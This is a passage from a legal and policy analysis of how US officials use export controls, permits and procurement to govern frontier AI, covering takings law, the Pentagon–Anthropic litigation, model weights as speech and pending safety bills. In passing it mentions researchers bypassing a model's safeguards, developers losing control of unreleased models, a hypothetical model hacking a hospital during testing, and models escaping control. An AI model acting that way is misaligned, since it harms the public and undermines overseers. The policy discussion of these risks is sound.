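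An export ban can't guarantee that. It would hold back countries that rely on American chips, mostly allies, far more than China. China already has limited access to the best American chips and wants its companies to use domestic ones. Chinese developers would still fall further behind than if they could buy freely, and American developers would start the halt with a large lead in computing power. That lead may be enough to make the risk of a short pause acceptable. But the bill has no time limit, and the lead would shrink the longer Congress argued about union jobs and electricity costs.

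A narrower bill could avoid some of these problems. Congress could let construction continue at sites whose main users submit their new models to federal testing, and halt it only at other sites. Each developer would then have a reason to change its conduct, and disagreements over wages or subsidies wouldn't hold up the safety rules. The government would need a testing body with enough staff to handle every large developer before the first halt took effect, or the testing backlog would itself stop construction.

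## Legal limits on conditions unrelated to the permit

A county that demanded model testing in return for a building permit would probably lose in court, mainly because its state has not given it power over AI models. The Supreme Court's best-known limits on permit conditions might not help the developer, since they protect land and money, and a demand for testing may take neither. BIS has much more freedom than a county because Congress exempted most of its decisions from the usual court review.

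### What the Supreme Court requires of permit conditions

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In four cases between 1987 and 2024, the Supreme Court considered whether officials can avoid paying by requiring owners to give up property in exchange for a permit. Lawyers call such a demand an exaction.

Under the nexus test, a permit condition must serve the same purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). A couple wanted to replace their beachfront bungalow with a larger house, and the commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their strip of beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court accepted that the commission could have refused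 the permit to protect the view, or required a public viewing spot. But it struck the condition down because a path for people already on the beach did nothing for people who couldn't see the water from the road.

In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added a second test, rough proportionality. Officials must make an individual finding that what they ask for matches the project's impact in kind and amount, though they don't need an exact calculation. Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing-supply shop in Oregon and pave its car park. The city asked for about a tenth of her land, partly for a public greenway along a creek and partly for a foot and cycle path. Both demands passed the first test, nexus, because paving increases flooding and a larger shop brings more traffic. But the city never explained why the greenway had to be open to the public, and it had found only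 that the path could offset some of the extra traffic.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of Florida land, much of it wetland, and offered to leave the other 11 acres undeveloped. The district told him to build on one acre instead, or pay to improve public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. The Court held that the tests also apply when officials deny a permit because the owner rejected a condition, and when they ask for money instead of land.

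The most recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024). The California county charged George Sheetz a traffic fee of $23,420 for a small prefabricated house, according to the law firm Schwabe, under a schedule that applied to new building generally. California's courts had exempted such fees from the tests, reasoning that the tests protect owners whom officials single out. The justices unanimously rejected that exemption. Justice Clarence Thomas had wanted to examine the distinction between general rules and individual demands since 1995, when the Court declined a case about an Atlanta rule requiring parking-lot owners to plant trees, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislative Exactions* (2024).

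A county therefore can't avoid the tests by writing its demands on data centres into a general ordinance. But the justices did not decide whether Sheetz's fee was valid, as Beverly notes in *SCOTUS Rules in Favor of Calif. Property Owner in Takings Case*. They also left open whether a fee for a whole class of properties needs the kind of individual finding that Tigard failed to make.

### Why a demand about conduct may escape the tests

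All four cases concerned demands for land or money. In 1999 the Court said that it had not extended rough proportionality beyond demands that owners give up property for public use, and *Koontz* later extended it only to demands for payment. Complying with a noise limit costs a data centre money, but the county doesn't receive the money. If such costs counted as payments, courts would have to apply the tests to every building rule.

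San Jose required builders of 20 or more homes to sell 15 percent of them at affordable prices. The builders called this an exaction, but in 2015 California's Supreme Court treated it as an ordinary restriction on how they could use their land. A permit condition requiring model testing looks more like San Jose's rule than like the traffic fee in *Sheetz*.

However, the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so a county that asked for a copy of the model weights might be asking for property, while one that asked only for a certificate from an outside laboratory probably would not be. The Court has also said that the two tests apply when a permit requires the owner to let inspectors in, although reasonable health and safety inspections should pass easily. It is much less clear that an inspection of a developer's cybersecurity would count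 as a health and safety inspection.

A conduct condition that escapes both tests must still satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. For ordinary economic regulation, this requires little more than a rational connection to a legitimate aim, so a developer would usually do better to argue that the county had no power to impose the condition.

### The English planning rule

Under English law, a condition's validity depends on why officials imposed it, regardless of what it takes from the owner. The leading case, *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), concerned two old aircraft hangars. The council had let a company store rubber in them for ten years, provided it then removed the hangars. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a condition must serve a planning purpose, relate fairly and reasonably to the permitted development, and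 not be so unreasonable that no sensible authority would impose it. Removing the hangars may have served a planning purpose, but it had too little to do with permission to store rubber in them, so the condition was invalid.

The rule also covers benefits that a developer offers freely. The backers of a wind turbine in Gloucestershire promised 4 percent of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council took the promise into account when it granted permission. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court found the permission unlawful because the money would have paid for general community benefits unrelated to the use of the land.

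In England, a demand for model testing would very likely fail as a planning condition because its purpose is to control a product. An American developer bringing a takings claim would first have to show that the county had demanded property or money. The English rule is clearer, and American states would do well to adopt it. It covers payments that both sides accept, such as some of the community funds that American data-centre builders now offer.

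### One county and three demands

Suppose a builder wants a conditional use permit for a data centre that a frontier developer will rent. The site would use 2 million gallons of water a day, but the local system has only 1 million to spare. The county demands that the builder recycle enough water to halve the site's use, protect model weights stored there from theft, and show that outside experts have tested each model trained there before its release. The table separates these demands into parts, because the form of a demand affects which legal tests apply, and adds a payment that the county might ask for instead.

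| Demand | Do the takings tests apply? | Result if they do | Power under state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle water on the site | Probably not | Pass | Clear |
| Give the county land for a recycled-water pipe | Yes | Pass, if it matches the site's water use | Clear |
| Fence and guard the building | Probably not | Pass | Good |
| Encrypt model weights and screen staff | Probably not | Fail | Doubtful |
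| Arrange outside tests before release | Probably not | Fail | Very doubtful |
| Pay into a fund for testing models | Yes | Fail | Very doubtful |

The county's demand that the builder halve the site's water use is easy to defend, because the shortage would justify refusing the permit and the cut would remove the shortage that the project causes. If the county instead told the builder to pay for a plant that recycles 5 million gallons a day for the whole town, the demand would fail rough proportionality, because the builder would be paying to cover five times the shortfall it caused.

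A permit condition that requires protecting the weights is harder to link to the site. A building full of valuable equipment may attract burglars, who take up police time, so the county can ask for a fence. But a hacker abroad who copies the weights over the internet doesn't burden local roads, pipes or police, and the harm would be much the same if the building stood in another county.

Of the three conditions, model testing has the weakest link to the permit. A county can refuse a permit because of a water shortage, but not because a model might help criminals hack hospitals. A demand for model testing would fail *Nollan* if the takings tests applied, but they probably don't apply unless the county asks for money or confidential material. Oddly, this means that a demand for a $10 million payment towards model testing would get much stricter review than an order to spend $10 million on it.

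State law would provide the stronger objection to such an order. A county has only the powers its state gives it. Most zoning laws are based on a model act of the 1920s, which allowed local governments to regulate buildings and land for health, safety, morals or the general welfare. "General welfare" is broad, but courts often hold that zoning controls how people use land and not who uses it. Courts in Virginia, the leading state for data centres, also read local powers narrowly. California's SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, so it would probably bar a county there from issuing such an order.

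A builder can sometimes avoid delay by paying a disputed fee under protest, getting the permit and then suing, as Sheetz did. In the earlier formula, this reduces T, the days lost, to zero. A developer can't do the same with a demand to delay a model, because winning the case wouldn't give it back the lost weeks.

An Army Corps regulation limits the conditions on the federal wetlands permit that OpenAI's landlord wants in Ohio. They must relate directly to the project's impacts, be proportionate to those impacts and be reasonably enforceable. A condition about testing OpenAI's models would fail the first requirement.

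### Why courts are a weaker check on export controls

Anyone harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can set the decision aside if the agency ignored the evidence, gave no sensible reason or exceeded its powers. The act also usually requires agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments. ECRA, the export control statute, exempts official functions under it from nearly all of these provisions. If Commerce refuses a licence without a sensible reason, the applicant generally can't ask a court to overturn the refusal on that ground.

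A company that disobeyed an order would get a formal hearing before the government could impose a civil fine. But disobeying would be a reckless way to test the order, because deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

A 2022 case brought by the textile company Changji Esquel suggests how hard the remaining routes are. Commerce had put the company on a list of restricted foreign companies over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. Changji Esquel argued that Congress hadn't authorised export controls for that purpose. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that ordinary judicial review was unavailable and that the company was unlikely to meet the much stricter test for showing that Commerce had acted beyond the statute. Commerce could therefore keep using an export control to punish a company over its alleged treatment of workers.

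An ultra vires claim is a claim that an agency acted outside its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw by a losing American football team. The challenger generally has to show that the agency went entirely beyond its authority and broke a specific prohibition, not just that it misread a statute. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had a weak statutory basis, but an ultra vires challenge to it might still have failed.

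Companies can also still bring constitutional claims. A developer could argue that officials punished it for its speech, or denied it due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. A company required to hand over a share of its export revenue could invoke the Export Clause.

Even then, judges tend to trust the government on national security, and officials can show a judge classified evidence that the company may never see. Unequal treatment is also difficult to prove. The government doesn't publish is-informed letters, as Just Security points out, so a developer that receives one can't easily find out whether a competitor with a similar model did too.

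### Retaliation and pressure through third parties

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say. In a retaliation case, the challenger must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech, but proving that it lawfully could have isn't enough.

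Officials also can't use a company to punish someone else's speech. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights organisation, alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. Lloyd's then cut its ties with the NRA.

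The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim go ahead. It held that Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but could not threaten insurers to suppress the NRA's message. The Court considered her words and tone, her power over the insurers, whether they took her remarks as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. A lower court later gave her immunity from damages, so even a strong claim may bring the victim no money.

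The clearest limit on pressuring a developer through its landlord or cloud company is the legal protection of speech. The Commerce Department could not lawfully tell Microsoft that it would get chip licences faster if it stopped renting computers to a developer that had criticised the President. The speech claim would be much weaker if the department told Microsoft to drop a developer that refused to test for biological weapons risks, because skipping a test is not usually speech.

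### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon directly raises the question of retaliation, although in this case officials wanted a developer to remove restrictions on its models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

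On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

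The Pentagon argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, and the company might quietly build its own moral views into the next version, which could then fail during an operation. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued in a statement that a company can decline the military's business but can't keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

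Anthropic replied that it didn't believe Claude was safe or reliable enough for the two uses, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. It also gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. It called the designation punishment for its public stand on AI safety.

The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, denied it due process and breached the procurement statute. In a memo, a Pentagon official had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Two days later, the same official emailed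 Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. In April it refused to suspend the company's designation as a supply chain risk, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

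The courts disagreed partly because the cases involved different statutes. The California case involved 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Washington case involved 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers manipulation by any person, so the Pentagon didn't need to show that Anthropic was hostile. That difference can't explain why the courts reached opposite conclusions about retaliation, since both cases arose from the same events.

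Lin has the stronger argument on retaliation, because the Pentagon treated criticism in the press as a danger in its own memo. The government has a much stronger case on its right to choose suppliers, which Lin also accepted. If the military wants a model without restrictions, it can buy one elsewhere. But that doesn't justify forcing a company that makes office furniture for the Army to stop using Claude, as Hegseth's order would have done.

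Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems under § 4713. Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order on contractors' other business, though the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

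### What that case would mean for an export order

A similar suit against the June export order would have had fewer grounds. Several of Anthropic's successful claims in California relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, including the claim that the designation was arbitrary. ECRA rules out such claims. The free speech, due process and ultra vires claims would have remained, but Lin rejected the ultra vires claim that Anthropic made against Trump's ban.

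Anthropic would have had some evidence of retaliation. Hegseth celebrated the export order, as Rozenshtein notes, and Commerce did not restrict other models that Anthropic said could produce the same results. But Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department. The government would also have had a much better defence than a memo complaining about the press. It could have argued that it acted because of Amazon's report on Fable 5's safeguards and would have done so whatever Anthropic had said about the Pentagon.

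A due process claim might have been stronger, because Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no hearing beforehand. The government can act before holding a hearing in a real emergency, so the claim would have depended on how urgent the danger was. In the Pentagon case, Lin found no urgency that justified skipping notice.

Even with a good claim, a developer might not have won relief before the export order ended, because the order lasted only 18 days. Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a case this complicated. The Washington court took four weeks to refuse temporary relief. For a short shutdown, q in the earlier formula is therefore low even when the judge is sympathetic.

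### Whether model weights are speech

If publishing model weights counts as speech, the First Amendment would also restrict export controls on them. The argument builds on a case from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program he had written. He sued and won in two courts, which held that source code can be speech. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, and the government settled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but other appeals courts have since treated source code as speech.

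Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. A programmer can read source code to learn how a program works, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. It borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock is a good way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, almost any object or act would count. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct.

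The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, however, warned in comments to a Commerce Department agency that the government may have to tailor any rules on models with downloadable weights to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT, 2024). Researchers publish weights so that others can study and criticise their work. Interpretability researchers need the weights to work out how a model produces its answers.

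Courts haven't settled the question, but Rozenshtein's view is more convincing for the transfers governments most want to control. The H200 export rule, for example, restricts whom a data centre may give weights to. A private transfer between two businesses looks more like selling a machine than publishing a paper. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest AI regulation.

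A model's answers are easier to treat as speech, because they are words that people read. Even so, a federal judge in Florida wrote that a chatbot company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises that ruling, and its position is the stronger one at least for users, because Americans have a right to receive information as well as to speak. Rozenshtein similarly notes that the government can't ban a video game even though nobody reads its machine code. These arguments bear on the June order, which took Fable 5 away from American users as well as foreign ones, although Commerce could reply that Anthropic chose how to comply.

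Even if a model's weights or answers are speech, the government could probably still require a licence before release. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a ban on publishing research is presumptively unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, but an approval process for releasing models is easier to defend if it has the right procedures.

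The Supreme Court set out such procedures in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to defend a refusal, and get a prompt ruling. Export licensing falls well short of this standard. The time limit can be paused while BIS waits for more information, and ECRA removes the ordinary way to challenge a decision in court. The withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case criticised the encryption rules for similar faults.

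*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts require them. For BIS, that would mean a firm deadline, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. All three would benefit a developer even if courts decided that weights are not speech.

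## Objections to governing by leverage and the laws proposed instead

Courts rarely overturn export controls, so Congress and the executive branch will mostly decide whether officials keep using them to govern AI. Critics of this practice range from groups that want much stricter AI rules to think tanks that want very few. Many accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model but object to how Commerce did it in June 2026.

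### A poor fit with the danger

Much of a developer's safety work has little to do with exports or buildings. The table compares four levers with five safety practices. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help with threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, often before release. Alignment work is research and training meant to make a model act as people intend, even when nobody is checking.

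| Safety practice | Chip export licence | Export order on a model | Federal lease | State or local permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Could cover models trained or run on the licensed chips | Only through talks on lifting the order | Could cover models at the site, as Order 14141 did | Very doubtful in law |
| Weight security | Yes, at the licensed site | Yes, if the order covers weights | Yes, and possibly after a copy leaves the site | Fences and guards only |
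| Incident reports | Could cover the licensed site | Only through talks, as with Anthropic | Could cover the site | Local harms such as spills |
| Control of internal use | Only on the licensed chips | Foreign staff only | Only at the site | None |
| Alignment work | Very little | Only through talks | Joint research, if the lease requires it | None |

Weight security fits export law best, because a thief can copy weights and send them abroad, the kind of loss such law is meant to prevent. Chip licences and federal leases could cover most of the other practices, but only at particular sites, so a developer can avoid the requirements by working elsewhere.

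Internal use is the most worrying gap. An export order can keep an unreleased model away from a developer's foreign engineers, but their American colleagues can go on using it. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund complained to senators that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Its letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asked for binding safety standards and independent audits.

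Alignment work is hard to require in a licence because BIS has no agreed way to measure it. An official can require a company to spend money on alignment research or give researchers access, but can't require it to make a discovery.

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. But opening a chatbot account takes little more than an email address, and users can hide their location with cheap software. An American could also have passed Fable 5's answers to a foreigner without breaking the June order's terms.

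This objection goes a little too far. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, published by the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that BIS has controlled encryption software for decades. It makes a narrower and more convincing objection, which is that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas Commerce cut off a whole service for every foreign national.

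The best reply is that officials can use a lever against a danger it wasn't designed for if the developer badly wants the approval. The June order concerned foreign access, yet it ended with a new classifier and promises about future models. In principle, officials could bargain for anything a developer can promise, including alignment work. But BIS would struggle to tell whether the developer had kept a promise to do alignment work. An order is also harder to defend when the promises it produces have less to do with exports.

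### Favouritism behind closed doors

The Center for American Progress warns that because the review scheme's rules and partners are secret, officials could quietly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. A party with a much better model could write and test its advertising faster, and the other party might never learn why it was behind. The think tank also imagines a president who delays one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps because his family has invested in the competitor.

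These examples are hypothetical, and the public evidence of actual favouritism is mixed. Commerce did not restrict the other models that Anthropic said could produce the same results, and R Street calls Anthropic a disfavoured firm. But officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly.

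Defenders can reply that any agency with the power to approve models could play favourites, including one that Congress created for the purpose. They can also argue that officials need some discretion over early access, because no rule could list in advance every hospital or power company that should get a model first. Both points are fair, but neither requires officials to keep their choices secret. The government could publish the list of partners on the day a model comes out, so that those left off it could complain and officials would have a reason to be careful.

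### Customers and allies who can't plan

A company that builds its product on a frontier model now has to consider that the government may withdraw the model overnight. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August argued that companies and their customers need to understand the rules, and that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models.

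Foreign governments have the same problem. R Street calls the June order an effective advertisement for countries to develop their own models or find other suppliers. William Reinsch, a former export-control official, warned in his CSIS column that strict controls push buyers towards substitutes, even inferior ones.

The reply is that emergencies are unpredictable. A hospital in Toronto could not have learned from any rule that researchers would get around Fable 5's safeguards three days after its release. Allies would also suffer if criminals used an American model to attack their power grids, so they have reasons to want a government that can step in. Anthropic kept its other models running, and a cautious customer can arrange a second supplier.

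All this is true, but the hospital could still have known how serious a flaw has to be before the government acts, how much notice it would get, and whether Canada was exempt. The June order specified none of this. R Street's warning about allies is a prediction rather than evidence of lost sales. A shutdown of less than three weeks probably did little lasting damage by itself, though a second or third would do much more.

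### Pressure to remove safeguards

An official who can delay a release could use that power to make a developer remove safeguards as well as add them. In the supply-chain dispute, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic because the company wouldn't drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand unconstitutional control over what models say as a condition of release. It cites the Trump administration's order against "woke AI" as a sign of interest in such control.

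The earlier inequality for a developer's choice, in which C is the cost of complying, suggests that this kind of demand may be the easier one to win. Anthropic's new classifier blocks some harmless requests, which costs the company money and annoys customers. Removing it would save money and reduce that annoyance, so C could be close to zero or even negative, and a developer without strong principles might give in to very slight pressure. The main risks of removing it are damage to the developer's reputation and lawsuits if someone misuses the less protected model.

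A safety statute would not remove this danger. A future president could appoint a licensing chief who regards a model's refusals as political bias, and the developer would still need that person's approval. Courts already offer some protection, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed, although the appeals court in Washington rejected the company's retaliation claim.

Even so, a statute can limit officials' reasons for acting. If they could block a model only because it might help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or because its developer might lose control of it, they could not lawfully hold it back until it answered more questions about politics. Lutnick's June letters set no comparable limit, and a vague statute would not either.

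### Safety as a bargaining chip

BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 on security grounds and then licensed it for sale to China after Nvidia agreed to share its revenue. An observer could reasonably conclude that the government was willing to set aside its security concern for money. If American officials later tell an ally that a model is too dangerous to export, the ally may suspect that a payment would change their minds. R Street argues that rules that look arbitrary encourage companies to game them and comply selectively. This would harm export controls generally, because the United States depends on companies and other governments to report smuggling.

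Environmental law could lose credibility in a similar way. Suppose a county lets a data centre exceed its water limit because the tenant has promised extra model tests. Residents would have less water, and the next builder refused over water would suspect that the county wanted something else. The moratorium bill in Congress at least states openly what conditions must be met in return for construction.

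Defenders can point out that regulators bargain routinely, and that asking a developer to fix the flaw that caused an order is very different from taking a share of its sales. By that standard the order against Anthropic looks much better than the chip deals, because the classifier addressed the reported bypass and the promises about future models concerned the same danger. The objection is strongest when the concession is unrelated to the risk, and officials could answer most of it by refusing to trade security restrictions for money.

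### The defence of existing powers

Congress had not given the government a better tool than these levers. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

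Export controls, by contrast, work within hours. Lutnick's letter arrived late on a Friday afternoon, and both models were offline that night. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that officials had first spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials believed, waiting for Congress would have been indefensible.

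The need to act quickly is the strongest argument in this defence, but it justifies the first few days of the order better than the period that followed. Once the models were offline, Commerce had time to publish its reasons, narrow the order or offer Anthropic a hearing. The security commitments support the defence less well, since some of the work was already under way and the detailed terms are still secret.

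Several critics would keep a government power to intervene but change how it works. The Center for American Progress says Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. The Atlantic Council thinks Fable 5 might still have been restricted under the rules it proposes. Third Way, a centrist think tank, goes further in *Check Before Launch*, calling for CAISI to check every frontier model before release.

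R Street objects to preclearance itself, whether officials call it an export control or a licence. It argues that all software has vulnerabilities and that developers should patch them as they appear. This argument is sensible for ordinary bugs, and on the public evidence Fable 5's flaw was closer to an ordinary bug than to a national emergency. The argument is much less convincing for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because patching the model afterwards would not undo an attack.

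Reinsch agrees that uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous, but he trusts technical fixes no more than export controls. He concludes that the United States should innovate faster than its rivals. Doing so might keep the country ahead of China, but it does nothing about dangerous models made in America.

### The bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

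The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The July version would work like this:

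1. A large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
2. A private verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, judges whether the framework would be adequate if the developer followed it.
3. An outside auditor certifies that the developer is following it.
4. The developer reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
5. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, Commerce can order the developer to suspend or restrict it.

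The last step would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another post there, notes that the bill has four definitions of a critical incident, three of which don't require harm. Developers would therefore have to report near misses, but Commerce could step in only when the danger was very great.

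Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that private verifiers have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that competition gives them a reason to improve. But a verifier may go easy on the companies it depends on for work. The July bill would have required Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the audit industry was still independent. It would also have given verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except where their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

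In November Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill. The original would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Like FRONTIER, the MONITOR Act relies on independent verifiers rather than direct government testing.

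The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or with customers. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. For example, a company whose model broke into a hospital's computers during a test would be liable for the damage even if nobody had told the model to do it.

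CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems without people directing the work. None of the levers allows anything similar. A construction halt can slow the growth of computing power, but it can't be applied only to research run by machines.

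The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, promise civil penalties and due process. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would have this power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

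The Center for American Progress also mentions the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to deal with some of these problems, but Hashim and colleagues don't count it among the three serious bills.

### Anthropic's own proposal

Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill with a much narrower blocking power. Anthropic says the bill sets out proposals it has promoted since June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

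Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

The numerical thresholds give some protection against favouritism, because officials would have to show the same level of danger for any company's model. They would also leave large gaps, since a model certain to help thieves steal $900 million would fall below the dollar threshold. The reported wording leaves unclear how likely the harm must be. A 1 percent chance of $50 billion in damage would meet the threshold if it refers to possible damage, but not if it refers to expected damage, which would be $500 million.

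The word "imminent" could be an even greater obstacle, since a model might shorten the work on a biological weapon by a year without anyone being close to using one. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft. The company had just been through the June shutdown, so it had good reason to want clear limits, but it also had an obvious interest in a high threshold.

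### How the replacements compare

| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Who decides | Timing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | Commerce; private verifiers assess developers | Incident reports within 72 hours, in the July version | Original sent to committee in July; revised version released in November |
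| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | Commerce; private verifiers assess models | Approval before release | Announced by its sponsor on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Commerce; government evaluators test models | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Discussion draft released on 2 December |
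| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Commerce; registered evaluators report risks | Reports within 72 hours of an assessment | Under revision |
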